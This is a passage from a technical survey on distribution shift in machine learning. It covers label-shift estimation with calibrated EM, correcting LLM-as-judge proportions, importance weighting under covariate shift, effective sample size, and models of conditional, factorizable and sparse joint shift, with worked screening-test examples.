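Uncalibrated EM has the largest error in every row, but calibration gives it the smallest, except under the mild shift on CIFAR-100, where the regularised estimator is slightly better. Better weights also improved predictions. Under the severe shift on CIFAR-100, EM raised accuracy by 14 percentage points without calibration and by 24 with it. On the retina photographs, calibrated EM added 3.6 to 4.7 points.

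Garg and colleagues confirmed and explained the ranking. They drew 100 data sets for each level of shift from a mixture of two normal distributions, MNIST and CIFAR-10. The mean squared error of calibrated maximum likelihood was as low as a tenth of the other methods', and its advantage was largest under severe shifts.

The likelihood method's advantage over black box shift estimation came from its use of graded scores, not from fitting the weights by maximising a likelihood instead of solving linear equations. When it was given only the predicted classes and the confusion matrix, it performed about as badly as black box shift estimation. In a further experiment on the synthetic data, exact posteriors were sorted into bins, and the error fell as the number of bins grew. With real data the gain is limited, because finer calibration needs more labelled examples and can overfit.

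Calibrated EM is a sensible default for a developer with a reasonable amount of held-out labelled data, but the confusion matrix methods are safer when calibration is in doubt. In all of these comparisons, the experimenters resampled a fixed data set by class, which guarantees that the prior shift assumption holds. The results show which estimator is best under that assumption, but give little evidence of how well any of them would work after a real change in the environment.

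Later work has mostly tried to loosen or clarify the calibration requirement. *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025), which studies estimators that tolerate departures from the model, proves that canonical calibration and linear independence are enough for a consistent estimator that converges at the desired rate. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) introduces a method for any classifier that outputs probabilities, and reports consistently better estimates than EM on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at several levels of calibration and shift. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) addresses class shares that keep changing during deployment, which a single estimate from one batch cannot track.

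### Language models as classifiers

When a language model classifies texts without any training examples for the task, there is no training class prior for the Bayes correction to divide by. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) substitutes an "implicit prior", the average of the model's predicted probabilities over a set of development examples. Smoothing prevents a zero prior for any class the model never predicts. Averaging the predictions is close to what Alexandari and colleagues recommend for ordinary classifiers, but it does not make the model calibrated. The 2026 paper therefore treats EM with this prior as a correction to test by experiment, with no guarantee that it finds the true class shares.

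Researchers also use language models as judges to estimate proportions, such as the share of answers that are correct. The judge makes errors, so its raw proportion needs the same correction as the positive rate of a screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) extends this correction from two categories to $k$, using a confusion matrix estimated from human-labelled examples. The matrix has $k\times k$ entries, so the estimate is unreliable when $k$ is large or some categories are rare. The paper suggests merging rare categories or, for ordered ratings, assuming that the judge confuses only neighbouring grades.

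*AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian tendencies in language models, uses the adjusted count in this way. To measure uncertainty, it repeatedly resamples both the models' responses and the annotated examples used to estimate the judge's error rates. Resampling only the responses would make the margin of error too narrow.

False positives can greatly inflate the raw count when the class of interest is rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) considers a language model that finds 90% of violations and wrongly flags only 0.1% of acceptable content. If 0.1% of all content violates the rules, about half of what the model flags is acceptable, and the raw count is 90% too high. The adjusted count removes this bias if the error rates are exactly right. The correction will be wrong if the rates come from a convenient validation set and the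 content that most people see is harder to judge.

Asking the same model repeatedly is no substitute for labels. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) simulated 500 items with ten judgements each and a true prevalence of 30%. When the true-positive rate exceeded the false-positive rate by only 20 percentage points, a statistical model without any labels overestimated the prevalence by 21 percentage points on average. Human labels for 50 of the items gave nearly as good an estimate alone as they did combined with all the machine judgements. A judge that barely distinguishes the classes has a nearly singular confusion matrix, so even many repeated judgements add little information about the classes' shares.

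*LLMSurgeon* (2026) uses the linear system to estimate the mixture of data that a language model was trained on. The classes are domains of text, such as programs in C and in C++. A separate classifier sorts the model's generated text into domains, and a confusion matrix measured on reference texts with known domains corrects for the classifier's mistakes. This requires $P(X\mid Y)$ to be the same for human and generated writing, so the classifier must confuse C with C++ as often in the model's output as in the reference texts. If the model's C++ were more typical than the C++ in the reference texts, this condition would fail, and the estimated mixture would be wrong even with unlimited output.

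## What follows if only the inputs change?

Covariate shift is the mirror image of prior shift. The distribution of inputs changes while the posterior stays fixed, so the deployment distribution is

$$Q(x,y)=Q(x)\,P(y\mid x).$$

"Covariate" is the statistical term for an input variable. *Discriminative Learning Under Covariate Shift* (Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) gives the examples of an image-processing system sent to a region with different vegetation and light, and a spam filter trained on public email collections that differ from the mail its users receive. Whether the posterior stays fixed in such cases depends on the causal process behind the data.

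The two assumptions can lead to very different estimates of prevalence. The screening test in the earlier example raised an alarm for 23.5% of people in the new population, which implies a prevalence of 5% under prior shift. Under covariate shift, as Tasche notes, the new class prior is the average of the old posterior over the new inputs. With the test result as the only input, that average is 27.7%, the same figure that EM reached in its first round.

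If the posterior $P(Y\mid X)$ is fixed, so is the best prediction for each input. A model that had learned the posterior perfectly would therefore need no correction under covariate shift, though it would under prior shift. Covariate shift harms an imperfect model when inputs for which it estimates the posterior poorly become more common.

### The importance-weighting identity

The expected loss in deployment can be rewritten as an average over the training distribution by multiplying and dividing by $P(x)$:

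$$R_Q(f)=\sum_{x,y}Q(x)P(y\mid x)\,\ell(f(x),y)=\sum_{x,y}\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\,P(x)P(y\mid x)\,\ell(f(x),y)=\mathbb{E}_P\big[w(X)\,\ell(f(X),Y)\big].$$

The importance weight $w(x)=Q(x)/P(x)$ now depends on the input, whereas under prior shift it depended on the class. Bickel and colleagues credit the result to Shimodaira's 2000 paper, *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. According to *Conditional Akaike information under covariate shift with application to small area estimation*, the term "covariate shift" first appeared in the same paper.

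Suppose that 80% of the patients in the training data are under 60, and that a model errs on 5% of them and on 15% of older patients. Its error rate in training is 7%. If only 40% of patients in deployment are under 60, the weights are $0.4/0.8=0.5$ for the young and $0.6/0.2=3$ for the old, and the weighted error rate is

$$0.8\times0.5\times5\%+0.2\times3\times15\%=11\%.$$

This is the error rate in deployment, and calculating it requires no labels from deployment. A developer can use the identity to evaluate a finished model or to train a new one by minimising the weighted average loss $\frac1n\sum_i w(x_i)\,\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$.

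### When training needs the weights

A family of models is correctly specified if some setting of its parameters reproduces $P(Y\mid X)$ exactly. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, briefly proves that training such a family needs no weights in large samples. With the negative log-likelihood, $-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$, as the loss, the true parameter $\theta^*$ has the lowest expected loss at every input $x$. The expected loss of any other $\theta$ exceeds this by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predicted distributions, which is never negative. A parameter that is best at every input is also best on average, however the inputs are distributed, so $\theta^*$ minimizes the expected loss in both unweighted training on $P$ and weighted training.

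The argument fails if no parameter is best everywhere. Suppose the true relation is $y=x^2$, the training inputs come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the deployment inputs come from a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. A developer fits a straight line by least squares.

| Line | Mean squared error in training | Mean squared error in deployment |
|---|---|---|
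| $y=1$, the best fit to the training inputs | 2 | 7 |
| $y=2x$, the best fit to the deployment inputs | 7 | 2 |

Unweighted training converges to the flat line, and more data only make the estimate of that line more precise. Weighted training, with $w(x)=e^{x-1/2}$, converges to $y=2x$. If the developer fitted a parabola instead, both methods would converge to $y=x^2$.

Shimodaira proved that in large samples the density ratio is the optimal weight for a misspecified model, and that equal weights are optimal for a correct one. For moderate samples the best choice lies in between, because weighting makes the estimate less stable. *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation* (Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller, 2007) describes a compromise that raises each weight to a power $\lambda$ between 0 (no weighting) and 1 (full weighting).

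Developers usually choose settings like $\lambda$ by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and measures the loss on the rest. But that loss estimates $R_P$, so it favours the wrong setting. Sugiyama and colleagues multiply each held-out loss by its importance weight. They prove that the result is an almost unbiased estimate of the deployment loss for any model and any loss function, if the weights are correct. In one experiment, they fitted a straight line to a curve, with 150 training inputs centred on 1 and deployment inputs centred on 2. Over 1,000 repetitions, the average deployment error was 0.356 when ordinary cross-validation chose $\lambda$ and 0.077 when the weighted version did. The best possible choices would have given 0.069.

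### How to estimate the weights

In practice nobody knows $Q(x)/P(x)$, but we can estimate it from unlabelled inputs drawn from both distributions. Estimating the two densities separately and dividing one by the other works poorly. *A Least-squares Approach to Direct Importance Estimation* (Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama, 2009) explains that a density is hard to estimate in high dimensions unless a good simple model of it is available. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate the ratio without estimating either density.

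**A classifier.** Bickel and colleagues train a second classifier to tell deployment inputs from training inputs. If there are $n$ training inputs and $m$ deployment inputs, and the classifier gives an input $x$ the probability $s(x)$ of coming from deployment, Bayes' rule gives

$$w(x)=\frac{n}{m}\cdot\frac{s(x)}{1-s(x)}.$$

With 9,000 training inputs and 1,000 deployment inputs, a score of 0.25 gives odds of 1 to 3 and a weight of $9\times\frac13=3$. The score has to be a calibrated probability, as in the likelihood method for prior shift, because a score of 0.5 for the same input would give a weight of 9. Bickel and colleagues also fit this classifier and the final model in one optimisation, since fixing the weights first does not generally give the best combination of the two.

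Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a textbook chapter, recommends logistic regression for estimating the weights and suggests capping them at a constant. Like a $\lambda$ below 1, the cap makes the estimate more stable but introduces some bias.

**Kernel mean matching.** Huang, Gretton and colleagues (2006), in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data*, choose weights that make the training sample resemble the deployment sample. Let $\Phi(x)$ be a list of features of the input. The method solves

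$$\min_{w}\ \Big\|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,\Phi(x_i)-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Phi(x'_j)\Big\|^2,\qquad 0\le w_i\le B,$$

where the $x'_j$ are the deployment inputs, $B$ caps the weights, and a further constraint keeps the average weight close to 1. If $\Phi(x)$ contained only $x$ and $x^2$, the weighted sample would match the mean and variance of the deployment inputs. Functions called universal kernels make it possible to match all moments at once without writing out an infinite list of features. The drawback, according to Kanamori and colleagues, is that the method has no principled procedure for setting its tuning parameters. A common rule of thumb sets the width of the kernel to the median distance between inputs, for which they see no strong justification.

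**Direct ratio fitting.** Kanamori and colleagues treat the ratio as an unknown function and fit a model $\hat w$ to it by least squares. This looks impossible, since nobody has observed any values of $w$ to fit. But when the squared error is expanded, the unknown ratio drops out of every term that depends on $\hat w$:

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\hat w(X)-w(X))^2\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[\hat w(X)^2\big]-\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\hat w(X)\big]+\text{constant}.$$

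The middle term follows from the importance-weighting identity, which gives $\mathbb{E}_P[w\hat w]=\mathbb{E}_Q[\hat w]$. Unlabelled samples are enough to estimate both remaining averages. If $\hat w$ is a weighted sum of fixed basis functions, the simplest version of the method only requires solving a system of linear equations. KLIEP, an older related method, minimises a Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of a squared error. In experiments by Kanamori and colleagues, the least-squares version was as accurate as the best existing method and took less computing time.

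*Density-ratio matching under the Bregman divergence* (Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori, 2011) shows that the three approaches are special cases of a single method. They all fit a model to the true density ratio and differ only in how they measure the misfit.

### Overlap and effective sample size

All of these methods require overlap, meaning that $P(x)>0$ wherever $Q(x)>0$. Otherwise the weight would be infinite. Dive into Deep Learning describes a startup developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Samples from healthy older men were hard to get, so the company used blood from university students as its healthy controls. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet, none of which would help with real patients. Reweighting could not fix this because the controls included no healthy older men.

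If 10% of deployment inputs are of a kind that never occurred in training, the weighted loss covers only the other 90%, and the average doesn't show that anything is missing.

Overlap can also hold on paper and fail in practice. Suppose the inputs have $d$ independent dimensions, each normally distributed with variance 1, and that the mean of each moves from 0 to $\delta$. Both densities are positive everywhere, so overlap holds. The weight is a product with one factor per dimension, $e^{\delta x_j-\delta^2/2}$, and each factor has a mean square of

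$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{2\delta X_j-\delta^2}\big]=e^{2\delta^2-\delta^2}=e^{\delta^2},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad \mathbb{E}_P\big[w(X)^2\big]=e^{d\delta^2}.$$

The mean weight is always 1, so a large mean square means that a few examples have very large weights and most have almost none. This determines the effective sample size. When the loss is unrelated to the weight, a weighted average over $n$ training examples, divided by their total weight, is about as precise as a plain average over

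$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{\mathbb{E}_P[w(X)^2]}$$

examples from deployment. The table uses $\delta=0.5$ and 10,000 training examples.

| Dimensions | Mean squared weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 7,788 |
| 5 | 3.49 | 2,865 |
| 10 | 12.2 | 821 |
| 20 | 148 | 67 |
| 40 | 22,026 | less than 1 |

A shift of half a standard deviation is modest, and in one dimension it reduces the effective sample size by less than a quarter. With the same shift in each of 20 dimensions, the mean squared weight is $e^{5}\approx148$, and 10,000 training examples carry about as much information as 67 equally weighted ones. About 127 of them account for half of the total weight. In 40 dimensions, only about 8 of the 10,000 lie as far in the direction of the shift as the average deployment input does.

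The small changes add up because each one increases the distance between the two distributions. The best classifier could tell a training input from a deployment input only 60% of the time by looking at one dimension, but 87% of the time by looking at all 20. An image or a text has far more than 20 dimensions, and they are not independent, so the table does not apply directly. Still, a classifier that separates old inputs from new ones almost perfectly is a sign that the weights will be useless.

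Dropping or compressing inputs brings the distributions closer together, but it can also break the assumption that justified the weights. Suppose that 2% of young people with a cough and 20% of old people with a cough have a certain disease, and that the share of old people among those with a cough rises from 20% to 60%. With age as an input, this is covariate shift. Without it, the probability of disease given a cough rises from 5.6% to 12.8%, so the posterior changes. Tasche proves that a reduced set of inputs preserves covariate shift for every new input distribution that satisfies overlap only if it retains all the information about the class that the full set contained. If only one of the 20 dimensions affected the label, a developer who knew which one could drop the other 19 and keep an effective sample of 7,788. Methods that train a network to represent old and new inputs similarly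 carry the same risk, since the representation may lose the information that kept the posterior fixed.

### Importance weights in deep networks

Even accurate importance weights may have little influence on a large neural network. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in 10,000 small photographs, with weights that favoured one class over the other by up to 256 to 1. Early in training, the weights changed how many test images the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, most of the weights made no visible difference. Networks trained with different weights agreed on 82% of test images on average, compared with 78% for networks that differed only in their random starting point.

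This happens because a network that already classifies every training example correctly can keep lowering the loss by becoming more confident. The loss on an example shrinks like $e^{-m}$, where the margin $m$ is the network's score in favour of the right class. A weight of 256 multiplies this loss by 256, which is the same as reducing the margin by $\log 256\approx5.5$. This fixed difference matters less and less as the margins grow without limit. Earlier theory had shown that simple linear networks converge to the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples of each class. Its position depends on where the examples are, which weighting them does not change.

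Byrd and Lipton found that the effect of weighting also faded in BERT, a language model that they trained to recognise paraphrases, but this took more than 100 epochs, and developers normally use three or four. When they flipped 5% of the photograph labels at random, so that the true classes overlapped, the weights still had little effect. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, restored some of the effect, as did batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Unlike weighting, discarding examples from one class did change the predictions.

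These experiments weighted examples by class, as one would for prior shift, so they are only indirect evidence about covariate shift, although the explanation also applies to weights that depend on the input. Byrd and Lipton also trained far longer than usual to see the limiting behavior, and they found that weighting did help when training stopped early.

Later work mostly explained the finding rather than overturning it. In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) derived the fading effect from the way gradient descent selects among solutions that fit the data equally well. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), when training stops after a finite number of steps, the weights can still improve the guarantee on deployment loss by affecting the margins and balancing the two distributions. The survey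 also describes methods in which a network learns the weights of its training examples along with the task. It therefore makes sense to choose weights, regularisation and stopping time together, and to check the result on labelled deployment data if any exist.

### How much accuracy any method can keep

The effective sample size describes what weighting costs, which may be much more than the shift itself costs. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove that for a correctly specified model, ordinary unweighted maximum likelihood is as good as any method can be, up to a constant factor in the worst case. Shimodaira had shown only that it was the best of the weighted likelihood methods, and only in the limit of infinite data. Apart from constants and logarithms, the excess loss in deployment is

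$$\frac{\operatorname{Tr}\big(\mathcal{I}_Q\,\mathcal{I}_P^{-1}\big)}{n}.$$

The Fisher information $\mathcal{I}_P$ measures how precisely the training inputs determine each parameter, and $\mathcal{I}_Q$ measures how much an error in that parameter matters in deployment. A shift causes large errors when predictions in deployment depend on parameters that the training data barely constrained.

For linear regression in the 20-dimensional example, the trace is $d+d\delta^2=20+5=25$, compared with 20 without the shift, so the shift raises the excess loss by a quarter. The corresponding quantity for weighted training is $22.5\,e^5$, or about 3,300, so in large samples weighting would make the excess loss more than 130 times as large as it is without weights. Unweighted regression does so well because the linear relation among the training inputs is assumed to hold even where there are very few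 of them.

Most of the argument depends on the assumption that the model is well specified. If it is misspecified, unweighted training can converge to the wrong answer, as the straight line did. Ge and colleagues show that weighting is then optimal in certain specially constructed cases if the weights are bounded, which they are not in the Gaussian example. They suggest that large modern models are flexible enough to count as approximately well specified, but their theorem does not establish this for deep networks. It requires a loss with a unique minimum (they relax this for one special model) and a sample larger than a polynomial in the number of parameters, and networks with more parameters than examples satisfy neither condition.

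At the other extreme, a developer might assume only that the posterior varies smoothly with the input. Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, study classification under this assumption. They measure the shift by how quickly training data thin out around a typical deployment input. Let $B(x,r)$ be the ball of radius $r$ around $x$, with distances scaled so that the whole input space has diameter 1. The transfer exponent $\gamma$ is the smallest number for which

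$$P(B(x,r))\ \ge\ C\,r^{\gamma}\,Q(B(x,r))$$

holds with some constant $C>0$ for essentially all deployment inputs and all radii. If the importance weights are bounded, $\gamma=0$. If some deployment inputs lie outside the region that training covered, $\gamma=\infty$. In between are cases that density ratios cannot describe. For example, the deployment inputs might all lie on a plane inside a three-dimensional cloud of training inputs. The ratio of densities does not exist there, but $\gamma$ is 1 and learning is still possible. In the opposite direction, from the plane to the cloud, $\gamma$ is infinite.

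With $n_P$ labelled training examples and $n_Q$ labelled deployment examples, the lowest achievable excess error in the worst case is proportional to

$$\Big(n_P^{\,d_0/(d_0+\gamma/\alpha)}+n_Q\Big)^{-(\beta+1)/d_0}.$$

Here $\alpha$ (at most 1) describes the smoothness of the posterior, and $\beta$ is larger when fewer inputs have label probabilities close to 50–50. If the deployment inputs are spread fairly evenly over $d$ dimensions, $d_0=2+d/\alpha$. The term in $n_P$ converts training labels into an equivalent number of deployment labels. With two dimensions and $\alpha=1$, and ignoring constants, 10,000 training labels are equivalent to 10,000 deployment labels at $\gamma=0$, about 1,600 at $\gamma=1$ and 100 at $\gamma=4$.

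The bound applies even to a learner that knows both input distributions exactly, so unlimited unlabelled data, and the perfect importance weights it would provide, cannot improve the rate. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts the majority label among the closest examples, achieves this rate without weights if the number of neighbours is suitable. Weights can still help between these two extremes. Ge and colleagues cite a result for kernel regression, a flexible method for fitting smooth functions, in which unweighted training with the right penalty is optimal if the weights are bounded, while capped weights are optimal if only their mean square is finite.

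Since $\gamma$ is unknown in advance, Kpotufe and Martinet also extend a procedure for choosing which deployment inputs to label. It requests labels only for inputs that have too few labelled examples among their nearest neighbours, and then classifies by nearest neighbours. Under mild further conditions, its error is within logarithmic factors of the best achievable rate, and when the training data already cover the deployment inputs densely enough, it will very probably request no labels.

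## How are changes in the conditional distributions modelled?

Suppose that the screening test from the earlier examples now clears only 70% of healthy people instead of 80%. It still catches 90% of the sick, and 5% of the new population are sick. The alarm rate is then

$$0.90\times0.05+0.30\times0.95=33\%.$$

The adjusted count still uses the old false-positive rate of 20%, so it gives a prevalence of $(0.33-0.20)/(0.90-0.20)$, or about 19%. Testing more people would only make this wrong estimate more precise. A developer who used the estimate to correct the posterior would tell doctors that 51% of alarms are right, when the true share is 14%.

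The alarm rate alone cannot reveal the mistake, because it depends on three unknowns. An alarm rate of 33% is consistent with a prevalence of 5% at the new false-positive rate, a prevalence of 19% at the old error rates, or a prevalence of 50% if the test now detects only 46% of the sick.

However rich the inputs are, unlabelled data alone cannot correct an unrestricted change in the posterior or in the class-conditional distributions, because any posterior $\eta(y\mid x)$, multiplied by the observed $Q(x)$, gives a valid joint distribution with exactly the observed inputs. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) point out in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* that this holds even if the inputs have not changed. An estimator given identical inputs will show no change in performance, even though the labels may have changed arbitrarily.

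Most methods limit the form that a change in the conditional distribution can take, so that unlabelled data can determine the change. Others limit only its size or assume that it is random. These assumptions can help a developer choose a model, but they are not enough to recover the new posterior.

### Location-scale changes within classes

One limit is to let each class move and stretch but keep its shape. Zhang, Schölkopf and colleagues (2013), in *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift*, use this limit for class-conditional shift, and speak of generalised target shift when the class prior changes as well. With a single feature, the location-scale version of the constraint is

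$$Q(x\mid y)=\frac{1}{a(y)}\,P\!\left(\frac{x-b(y)}{a(y)}\,\Big|\,y\right),\qquad a(y)>0.$$

Each class has its own stretch $a(y)$ and displacement $b(y)$, and if there are several features, each has its own pair. Setting $a=1$ and $b=0$ gives ordinary prior shift. The drifting sensor from the first section, which added two units to every reading, has $a=1$ and $b=2$ for both classes.

Suppose that a blood marker is normally distributed with variance 1, with mean 0 in healthy people and 3 in sick people, and that the test raises an alarm above 1.5. A new reagent then adds one unit to every reading. The false-positive rate rises from 7% to 31%, and the adjusted count gives an estimate of 32% when the true prevalence is 5%. The readings contain more information than the alarms. They form a large cluster around 1 and a small one around 4, as expected if both classes had moved up by one unit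 and 5% of people were sick.

Another explanation fits equally well, in which the healthy moved up by four units, the sick moved down by two, and 95% of people are sick. The two classes have the same shape, so they can trade places without changing the overall distribution of readings. This ambiguity would disappear if one class were skewed and the other symmetric, because no displacement or stretch could turn one into the other. Otherwise, the developer needs a reason to prefer one explanation. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Transferable Components* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) adds a penalty that grows as $a$ moves away from 1 and $b$ from 0, because changes are expected to be small. In the example, this penalty favours the correct explanation.

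Gong and colleagues also consider the original model too restrictive because it requires every feature to follow the location-scale rule. Real data often include features that are very noisy or that no displacement and stretch can match.

### Features that are stable within each class

Gong and colleagues instead look for a part of the input that has kept its class-conditional distribution, and let the rest change in any way. They take $d$ linear combinations of the original features, $W^\top X$, and assume that

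$$Q(W^\top X\mid Y)=P(W^\top X\mid Y).$$

Nobody can check this equation directly without deployment labels. The method therefore reweights the training classes and looks for combinations whose overall distribution then matches deployment. With $\Phi$ as the list of features used in kernel mean matching and $w(y)$ as the weight of each class, it minimises

$$\Big\|\mathbb{E}_P\big[w(Y)\,\Phi(W^\top X)\big]-\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\Phi(W^\top X)\big]\Big\|^2$$

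over both $W$ and $w$. A combination that is unrelated to the label could match perfectly and be useless, so a further term rewards combinations that retain information about the label.

Older methods looked for combinations of features with the same overall distribution in training and deployment, $P(W^\top X)\approx Q(W^\top X)$, and assumed that the posterior given those combinations was also the same. Gong and colleagues object that it is unclear when this assumption would hold. Suppose that a second test for the same disease catches 80% of the sick and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy in both populations. Its alarm rate falls from 45% at the training prevalence of 50% to 13.5% at a prevalence of 5%. An older method would discard this test because its alarm rate has changed, although it is the stable feature a developer needs. The adjusted count from this test gives the true prevalence,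 $(0.135-0.10)/(0.80-0.10)=5\%$.

The method of Gong and colleagues would not discard it, but it could not tell from the alarm rates alone which test to trust. A prevalence of 5% explains the second test perfectly, and a prevalence of 19% explains the original test perfectly, though its false-positive rate has changed. Their theorem excludes such cases with two conditions. First, the class-conditional distributions of $W^\top X$ must be linearly independent, so that the chosen features distinguish the classes. Second, for any numbers $c_y$ and $c'_y$, the combinations

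$$c_y\,P(W^\top X\mid Y=y)+c'_y\,Q(W^\top X\mid Y=y)$$

for the different classes must also be linearly independent, unless they are zero. Then a perfect match implies that the features are stable and that the estimated class shares are correct. A single yes-or-no test whose error rates have changed always violates the second condition, because its distributions have too few dimensions to be independent. Richer features can satisfy it.

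The second condition rules out a change in one class that cancels a change in another. For two classes, Gong and colleagues use the angle $\theta$ between the changes to describe how close they come to cancelling. If $J$ is the remaining mismatch in the objective above, the squared distance between the reweighted training distribution and the deployment distribution is at most $J$ for angles up to 90° and at most $2J/\sin^2\theta$ for larger ones. The bound is $8J$ at 150° and about $66J$ at 170°. At 180° the changes can cancel completely, and the bound is infinite. The angle depends on $Q(X\mid Y)$, so a developer without labels cannot measure it and has to argue from knowledge of the problem that the changes do not cancel.

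If too few useful features are stable, the same method can search for features that are stable except for a displacement and a stretch. This combines the method with the location-scale model.

### Factorizable joint shift

He, Yang and Wang (2022), in *Domain Adaptation with Factorizable Joint Shift*, limit the importance weight instead. They assume that it is a product of one factor for the input and one for the label:

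$$\frac{Q(x,y)}{P(x,y)}=u(x)\,v(y).$$

If $u$ is constant, this is prior shift, and if $v$ is constant, it is covariate shift. Every other case is a sequence of the two. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) proves this for labels of any kind, building on an earlier result by Dong and colleagues. For example, a disease might become rarer while its symptoms stay the same, and a clinic might then start to admit more old people, regardless of whether they are sick. The first change multiplies the training distribution by $v(y)$ and the second by $u(x)$.

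The input factor cancels from the posterior:

$$Q(y\mid x)=\frac{v(y)\,P(y\mid x)}{\sum_{y'}v(y')\,P(y'\mid x)}.$$

This looks like the Bayes correction for prior shift, but $v(y)$ is no longer the ratio of new to old class shares, because the change in inputs also affects those shares. With two classes, the shift multiplies everyone's odds of disease by the same number, $r=v(\text{sick})/v(\text{healthy})$.

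Unlabelled data provide no information about $r$, because for any positive $r$ a developer can match the observed input distribution exactly by choosing $u(x)=\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\big/\sum_y v(y)P(y\mid x)$. The table applies this formula to the 33% alarm rate, using the posteriors of the original test.

| $r$ | Implied prevalence | Implied share of correct alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.037 | 5% | 14% |
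| 0.228 (prior shift) | 19% | 51% |
| 1 (covariate shift) | 34% | 82% |
| 19 | 80% | 99% |

Tasche (2022) pointed out in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* that the model is not fully identifiable without deployment labels or further assumptions, and that with two classes it is compatible with every possible prevalence. The estimation method of He, Yang and Wang trains one neural network for $u$ and another for $v$. Without deployment labels, any pair that matches the inputs minimises its objective. Plain covariate shift always provides such a pair, so a good match is not evidence that the estimated label factor is right.

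The model becomes useful if the new class shares are available from another source. With two classes, exactly one value of $r$ then fits. If the prevalence is 5% according to health statistics, the first row of the table applies, and its 14% agrees with the true share of correct alarms. The ordinary Bayes correction with the same prevalence would give 19%, because it does not account for the increase in the alarm rate. The 14% is a close approximation, since the test's performance changed only for healthy people and the shift is therefore not exactly factorizable. The calculation has the same form as the adjustment by Heiser and colleagues that matches average predictions to a known class distribution.

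Another way to fix $r$ is to require that the input factor leave the class shares unchanged, which makes $v(y)$ equal to $Q(y)/P(y)$ again. Tasche shows that the EM method for prior shift then still applies. Suppose the inputs in each of two classes are normally distributed, but the density of the deployment inputs has three peaks. No mixture of the two old classes has three peaks, so prior shift cannot hold exactly. A further change in the inputs may account for the difference, and if it meets the requirement, the posterior from EM remains correct. EM is therefore valid somewhat more broadly than under prior shift alone. But the requirement is an assumption about the labels, which the unlabelled inputs cannot confirm.

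### Sparse joint shift

The model of Chen and colleagues allows the label and a few features to change together in any way, as long as the remaining features keep their distribution given both. If $x_I$ stands for the few shifted features and $x_R$ for the rest, then

$$Q(x_R\mid x_I,y)=P(x_R\mid x_I,y).$$

One example is a model that predicts which customers will leave a company. Two years after training, more customers leave in some American states and fewer in others. Within each state, however, the other features look the same as before, both among customers who leave and among those who stay. Tasche suggests a medical case, in which a test's error rates change overall but stay the same within each combination of age group and gender.

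This could explain the failure of the screening test. Suppose the test has always flagged 10% of healthy people under 60 and 50% of healthy people over 60, and catches 90% of the sick at any age. Three quarters of the healthy people in the training data were under 60, so the overall false-positive rate was 20%. In deployment, only half of the healthy people are under 60, so the rate is 30%. Applying the adjusted count to each age group separately gives the right answer.

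| Per 1,000 people in deployment | Under 60 | Over 60 |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | 480 | 520 |
| Alarms | 52 | 278 |
| Alarms expected if nobody were sick | 48 | 260 |
| True-positive minus false-positive rate | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Estimated number of sick people | 4 / 0.8 = 5 | 18 / 0.4 = 45 |

The total is 50 sick people, or 5%. Prior shift holds within each age group, so the posterior correction also works there, with the group's own class shares in place of the overall ones:

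$$Q(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \frac{Q(y\mid x_I)}{P(y\mid x_I)}\,P(y\mid x).$$

The share of correct alarms is 8.7% among the young and 14.6% among the old. *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification* (Tasche, 2023) derives this formula and the corresponding version of the confusion matrix method. Splitting the data increases the sampling error. With 1,000 people, the standard error of the estimated prevalence is about 3 percentage points even if all the error rates are known exactly, mostly because the test separates the classes poorly among the old.

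A developer often does not know which features have shifted. Chen and colleagues prove that unlabelled data can still identify the deployment distribution if the remaining features separate the classes well enough. Specifically, for every candidate set $J$ of at most $m$ features, and at every fixed value of the features in $I$ and $J$, the joint densities of all the other features with each class must be linearly independent. The shift has to be sparse because, if $m$ is more than half the number of features, $I$ and $J$ together may cover all of them and leave none to separate the classes. Tasche's version of the condition requires an invertible confusion matrix within every stratum. The condition fails if the shifted features already contain all the information about the label, so in the screening example the test result must add information about disease beyond what age provides.

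To estimate the shift, Chen and colleagues look for an importance weight $w(x,y)$ that depends on the label and at most $m$ features and makes the reweighted training inputs resemble the deployment inputs. Their method, SEES, has one version for continuous features and another for discrete ones. On real data with natural shifts, SEES reduced the error in estimating a model's performance by up to 66% compared with standard approaches. It also helps explain the shift by identifying which features the weight depends on.

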